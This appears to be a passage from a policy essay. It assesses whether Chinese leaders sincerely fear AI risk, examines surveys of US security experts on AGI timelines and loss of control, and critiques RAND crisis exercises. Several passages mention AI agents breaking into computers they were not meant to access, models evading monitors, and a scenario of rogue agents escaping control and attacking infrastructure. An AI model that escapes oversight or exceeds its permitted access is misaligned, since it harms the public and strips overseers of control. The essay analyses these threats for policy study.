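People who think the concern is genuine can point to the standards committee's blunt warnings, Xi's respect for scientists like Yao, and the setting of the April 2025 speech. Xi gave the speech to his own Politburo, and party officials across China had to study the summary. The strongest language about AI risk appears in a domestic technical document, while the 2026 Shanghai speech was mild. If talk of AI risk were only for foreigners, the strongest language should appear at international conferences.

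The vocabulary supports a more sceptical reading. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure", and party documents use it for bridges, borders and the party's own rule. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. In the April 2025 summary it describes AI that people can rely on and, a few paragraphs earlier, chips and software that China can make without foreigners. The rules China enforces most visibly are about content. Since 2023 the makers of public chatbots have had to uphold "core socialist values" and show regulators that their models refuse forbidden questions.

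In November 2025 Xi led another study session, on keeping order online. Yet CSET, in the introduction to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), judges that he sees AI as more of a help than a threat to the party's control of the internet. If so, when he mentioned unprecedented risks in April, he probably did not mean only chatbots that criticise the party. He could have meant loss of control over AI, but also unemployment or dependence on American technology.

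Diplomatic advantage explains the new organisation in Shanghai rather well, and also why requests for human control so often come with complaints about export controls. China gives up little by sounding responsible while Trump calls the danger a hoax. But a government can benefit from a position and also believe it, as Sunak probably did when he offered to host a summit.

The evidence so far suggests that the scientists and the officials who write standards are sincerely concerned, and that Xi at least knows their vocabulary. There is very little sign that he would give anything up to address the concern. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher in the DigiChina collection, thinks China expects to win by putting AI to use and does not see a race to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks China's leaders see falling behind as the existential threat. Both views are compatible with safety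 rules, but neither suggests that China is about to propose a pause. In the Shanghai speech, Xi encouraged countries to share open-source AI. No government can recall a model's files once a company has published them, so anyone seriously worried about misuse would want some exceptions to open sharing.

Outsiders would learn more from how China acts when safety requires sacrifices than from more words about it. Its regulators can already keep a chatbot from the public, a power they acquired to control content and that neither the US CAISI nor Britain's AISI has. If they began to hold back commercially valuable models because tests showed that the models helped with biological weapons or evaded their monitors, neither mere positioning nor censorship would explain it well. If the compulsory tests continue to focus mainly on politics, the sceptics are right about what "safety" means in practice.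 If China stopped mentioning human control once the United States relaxed its chip rules, that would suggest it had been bargaining.

The incident channel could provide another test of whether Xi fears losing control of AI. American companies have admitted that their agents broke into other organisations' computers. If a Chinese laboratory's agents did the same in a foreign network, warning Washington would embarrass a Chinese company and reveal something about its models. Leaders interested only in their reputation would therefore keep quiet, but leaders who feared losing control of AI would have a reason to send a warning quickly. That warning would give Bessent or his successor better evidence of what Xi believes than any official summary has given, though the two governments would probably keep it secret.

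## Surveys and crisis exercises: what officials say and do when asked

Outsiders have to infer what Xi Jinping believes about AI from his speeches and his government's actions. American officials are easier to study because researchers can survey them or observe them in simulated crises. Officials who answer in confidence also have less reason to exaggerate their own part in events than the sources behind much of the press reporting, though their answers don't commit them to anything.

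### What 111 security professionals think

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). IST sent 350 invitations to its own contacts and to people they suggested, and offered $150 for answering more than 70 questions. The survey was completed by 111 people, 16 of them in an interview. About 87 per cent were working or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Of these, nearly half had served in the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff and OSTP.

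The survey defined AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for their arrival was 2032, and 80 per cent of respondents expected them by 2035. In 2016, Obama's advisers had said such systems were very unlikely to arrive within 20 years.

For each forecast, respondents gave the years by which they thought the event had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening. Seventeen gave years in an impossible order, such as a 50 per cent year earlier than the 10 per cent year. Most respondents work on AI strategy, so officials in general would probably find such forecasts at least as hard to handle.

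Respondents' median estimate was a 33 per cent probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 per cent. They were much less worried about mass death. Only 26 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. These answers are consistent only if many respondents think AI can escape control without killing millions, or if they understood "outside human control" broadly enough to include an agent breaking into a computer it was not meant to access. IST stopped collecting answers six days before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack, so that incident cannot explain the figures.

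The respondents, like Obama and Vance, put misuse first. When asked to rank the three greatest threats from AI to American security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries and 39 per cent included people gradually handing decisions over to AI.

The respondents had little confidence in the government's readiness, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." They split evenly on whether there would be reliable warning signs of general AI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical, whereas Obama's committee had assumed that officials would see it coming. In written comments, several said that the government has no procedure for acting on a warning sign. Asked about gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, 59 per cent chose the speed of response and 48 per cent chose laws and regulations.

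Many also complained that the government depends on companies to tell it what AI can do. One described a reliance on "industry voices" and "no independent capacity for evaluation". The Commerce Department does have a testing centre, but it needs companies' cooperation, and the federal government was losing technical staff that summer. Another respondent warned that officials who cannot check a company's claims may write policy that serves its profits.

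Trump's officials had this problem in June, when Amazon and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous a jailbreak was. But IST does not count how many respondents made the complaint, so it is unclear how widely it was shared. IST had also asked respondents for the most significant gap in the security community's understanding of AI, which invites them to name one.

### How far to trust the numbers

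If IST had drawn 111 people at random from a large population, the margin of error would have been

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 111) ≈ 0.093,

or about 9 percentage points either way. The 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 per cent confidence, and the two 0.5s represent an evenly divided opinion, which gives the widest margin. For example, 54 per cent of respondents expect AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. With a random sample, the figure for the whole population could plausibly be anything from 45 to 63 per cent.

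However, the formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and IST did not draw one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI an important issue are probably overrepresented. Answers from the 239 people who did not complete the survey could change the results by far more than 9 points. Some 87 per cent of respondents, or about 97 people if all of them answered this question, put the probability of AI operating outside human control at 10 per cent or higher. The figure for everyone invited would be 28 per cent if none of the 239 agreed and 96 per cent if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the margin of error does not rule them out.

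IST's most quoted result is that 61 per cent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable, but only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk above their limit, 9 put it in the same range, and 22 put it below. An appendix is headed "Most experts place the AI-catastrophe risk above their own acceptable threshold", although 25 out of 56 is less than half. The foreword also describes respondents as leaning towards caution over speed, based on 32 per cent against 29, a difference of about three people.

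According to the Institute for Security and Technology's web page *AI and the Future of National Security*, which summarises the report, 33 per cent of respondents expect AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33 per cent is the median probability respondents gave for that outcome. An official who reads only the summary would conclude that two-thirds of the experts do not expect it, although 87 per cent see a serious chance of it.

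IST ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting predictions, helped design the questions. The Future of Life Institute's interest is more likely to have affected the choice of subject than the answers. A group worried about extinction would naturally ask about acceptable levels of catastrophic risk, while a survey paid for by a chip company might have asked about the acceptable risk of falling behind China.

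Even accurately reported opinions are a poor guide to policy. Many of the respondents had worked at the Pentagon, whose January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who privately thinks the risk is too high can still carry out that strategy.

### A second survey with different people

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank whose members include many former officials and business leaders, opened its own survey on the same day as IST. Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, and CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* gives the wording of the questions.

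| | IST | CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 111 complete | 362, of which 237 covered every section |
| Recruited from | IST's contacts and people they suggested | CFR's members and partner institutes abroad |
| Government experience | 87 per cent had worked or still worked for the US government | 12 per cent of those who named their sector worked for a national government |
| Supporter | Future of Life Institute | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
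| Main subjects | Dates for AGI, loss of control, weapons, readiness | Who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and who will govern it |

CFR did not ask when AGI would arrive or how likely people are to lose control of AI, so its survey cannot confirm IST's figures on either. But both groups of respondents thought governments were falling behind. Only 5 per cent of CFR's respondents expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep pace with AI. Nearly 70 per cent thought the leading AI companies would gain more power from it than any other non-state group, and many feared that those companies would capture their regulators. Many of IST's respondents had the same worry. It is a little more credible because it appears in both surveys, although both samples come largely from the same Washington circle of think tanks and former officials.

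In CFR's survey, 54 per cent of respondents expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread to dozens of states and other groups, and 46 per cent expected a few to keep it. Only 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over, the largest age group, expected that concentration, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49 and 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. Among the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57 per cent expected concentration, the reverse of the overall result. Serving officials are mostly under 65, so the overall figure probably misrepresents their views.

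CFR also asked what would change the outlook. More than 70 per cent of respondents said a serious AI accident would make the world's rules on AI more coherent, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* calls an accident the "most likely trigger" for change. But the questionnaire asked how much each of seven events would matter if it happened, not which was most likely to bring change. A binding treaty also scored above 70 per cent.

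### How a crisis exercise works

A tabletop exercise comes a little closer to observing behaviour, because players have to choose between options while others argue with them. RAND's Infinite Potential series is the largest on advanced AI. Girven, who works on it, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

Ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator acts as the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so senior people can fit it in.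 Afterwards, RAND's analysts use the notes to identify the judgements that divided the players and the tools and plans the players wished they had.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a single scenario, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. In the first turn, an unknown attacker has hit American vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, investigators find that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories.

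In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They recognised that they could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week. They also wanted to switch off dangerous machines but did not know which ones, or whether the government could do it. In the second turn, they looked for ways to attack the agents, from isolating a single data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what the public should do, and the players disagreed about whether to encourage people to smash infected machines.

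From these discussions, Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to trace an AI attack quickly, harden critical infrastructure and write a response plan in advance. These recommendations are sensible, but the exercise's design made something like them almost inevitable, because players who face a disaster without a plan will ask for one. RAND set out to find which capabilities and plans players would want, starting from the view that policy on AGI will probably develop through crises more than through laws passed in advance. If the same people had started two years before the attack, they might have asked for limits on the companies that built the agents. RAND does sometimes ask players to work backwards and consider prevention, but only after they have seen the disaster.

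The scenario also assumes that AI can escape control, which real officials disagree about. In the second turn, an expert tells the players that this has happened, and the rules require them to accept it. An official who would dismiss the claim in real life can play the whole game without changing his mind. The first turn is more informative because the players have to reason about a cause that nobody has confirmed.

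Only 17 of the 50 players across the four runs were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, many of whom study AI for a living. Open Philanthropy helped fund this work, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

### What players did in other exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario closer to the argument about a race. American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Across six runs, players most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give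 up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

That resembles the split in Trump's White House, and it suggests that participants had formed their views before the exercise, since they all received the same facts and still disagreed. The scenario may also have favoured the first group by opening with a Chinese sprint. In a separate discussion of AGI, panellists cautioned against treating competition with China as a simple or symmetric race, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026).

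The players in Two Moonshots also had to judge whether the company's claim to have reached AGI was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Governments relied on whatever the developer chose to share, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. The organisers of an exercise decide how much each player knows at the start, so they may have built in some of this dependence. Still, the dependence matches what IST's respondents said about their own jobs.

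*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) presents a misuse scenario in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Across ten runs, the 119 participants debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. They first asked for better disease monitoring, which officials would also want against a natural outbreak. Dean Ball calls this kind of measure robust.

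In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full day of AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The office's involvement shows that people near the prime minister thought the subject worth a day. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most difficult scenarios, and calls its findings preliminary. The recommendation is the report's own, and Canadian officials may not have accepted it.

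Intelligence Rising is older than the RAND series. Teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances over several years, so they can cause a crisis as well as respond to one. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. They conclude that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. But the game's rules determine how dangerous a race is, so losses to a runaway AI reflect what the game's designers believe. How often players raced after seeing the danger, compared with how often they cooperated, is better evidence. Facilitators' memories are a weak way to measure this, because people remember dramatic collapses more easily than uneventful agreements.

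In all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency, players wanted a private channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open one for AI incidents. The idea is far too common to trace to the exercise, because Washington has had a hotline to a nuclear rival since 1963.

### Experiments on how officials use evidence

Economists have measured the effect of evidence on officials more rigorously, though not in AI policy. Jonas Hjort and three colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), ran two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs once they knew the results. In the second, the researchers gave randomly chosen mayors evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes.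 This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

The mayors who received the information were chosen at random, so the information probably explains the difference. The evidence from each of the episodes in Washington, London and Beijing is weaker.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops how well they expected a development programme to work, showed them results, and asked again. The policymakers changed their estimates more when the results were better than they expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect.

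An example shows why this matters. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 6. The standard rule for combining the two is

new estimate = 2 + *w* × (6 − 2), where *w* = *s*₀² ÷ (*s*₀² + *s*₁²).

Here *s*₀ is the official's own uncertainty and *s*₁ is the study's. If the two are equal, *w* is one half and the official should expect 4 points. If the study is three times as uncertain as the official, *w* is one tenth and the official should expect 2.4 points. An official who ignores uncertainty moves to the same number in both cases.

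Forecasts about AI are far more uncertain than most programme evaluations. An official with this habit of giving uncertainty too little weight would treat IST's median of 33 per cent much the same whether the answers ranged from 30 to 36 per cent or, as they did, from 15 to 75. When Downing Street left the words "highly uncertain" out of its November announcement on AI, it removed information that many listeners might have underweighted anyway. The preference for good news is harder to apply, because a warning about extinction is bad news for a minister who is counting on AI for economic growth but may be welcome to one who already wants to regulate.

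The Brazilian result is probably a poor guide to how officials respond to warnings about advanced AI. A mayor can send reminder letters cheaply on his own authority. Other governments have already tried them, few people object, and the extra revenue soon shows whether they worked. Slowing AI development would be expensive, would need the agreement of several departments and perhaps of China, and would face well-funded opponents. If it worked, the official could never prove that it had prevented a disaster. No earlier superintelligence exists to evaluate, so an adviser can offer arguments, partial precedents and forecasts but no trial. The Brazilian figure is a more reasonable guide to smaller requests, such as writing a plan for shutting down infected systems, because they are more like sending reminder letters.

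### The test that nobody has run

No published study appears to have tested whether a briefing or an exercise on AI changes what an official later decides. IST and CFR each asked people for their opinions once. Smith and colleagues did not measure players' beliefs before and after the exercise, compare the players with similar officials who did not take part, or track what they did after returning to their departments. Their study therefore can't show whether the exercise led players to change their agencies' plans.

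A proper test would resemble the one in Brazil, but there are too few officials. Suppose 30 per cent of them would take some step anyway, and a briefing raises that to 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs about

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

officials in each group, or roughly 700 altogether. (The 7.84 comes from the usual standards for how often a test may give a false alarm or miss a real effect.) Brazil has more than 5,000 mayors, but only a few dozen people in Washington have much say over frontier AI, and they talk to one another, so a briefing for one soon reaches the rest.

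There are enough state and city governments for a trial of modest measures, such as emergency plans for an AI-enabled attack on a water system. RAND could also draw lots to decide which interested offices take part in the exercises it already runs this year and which wait until next year. After twelve months it could check which offices had written a plan, hired a specialist or asked for a budget. With 20 or 30 offices, RAND could detect only a large effect, and there are too few heads of government to study this way.
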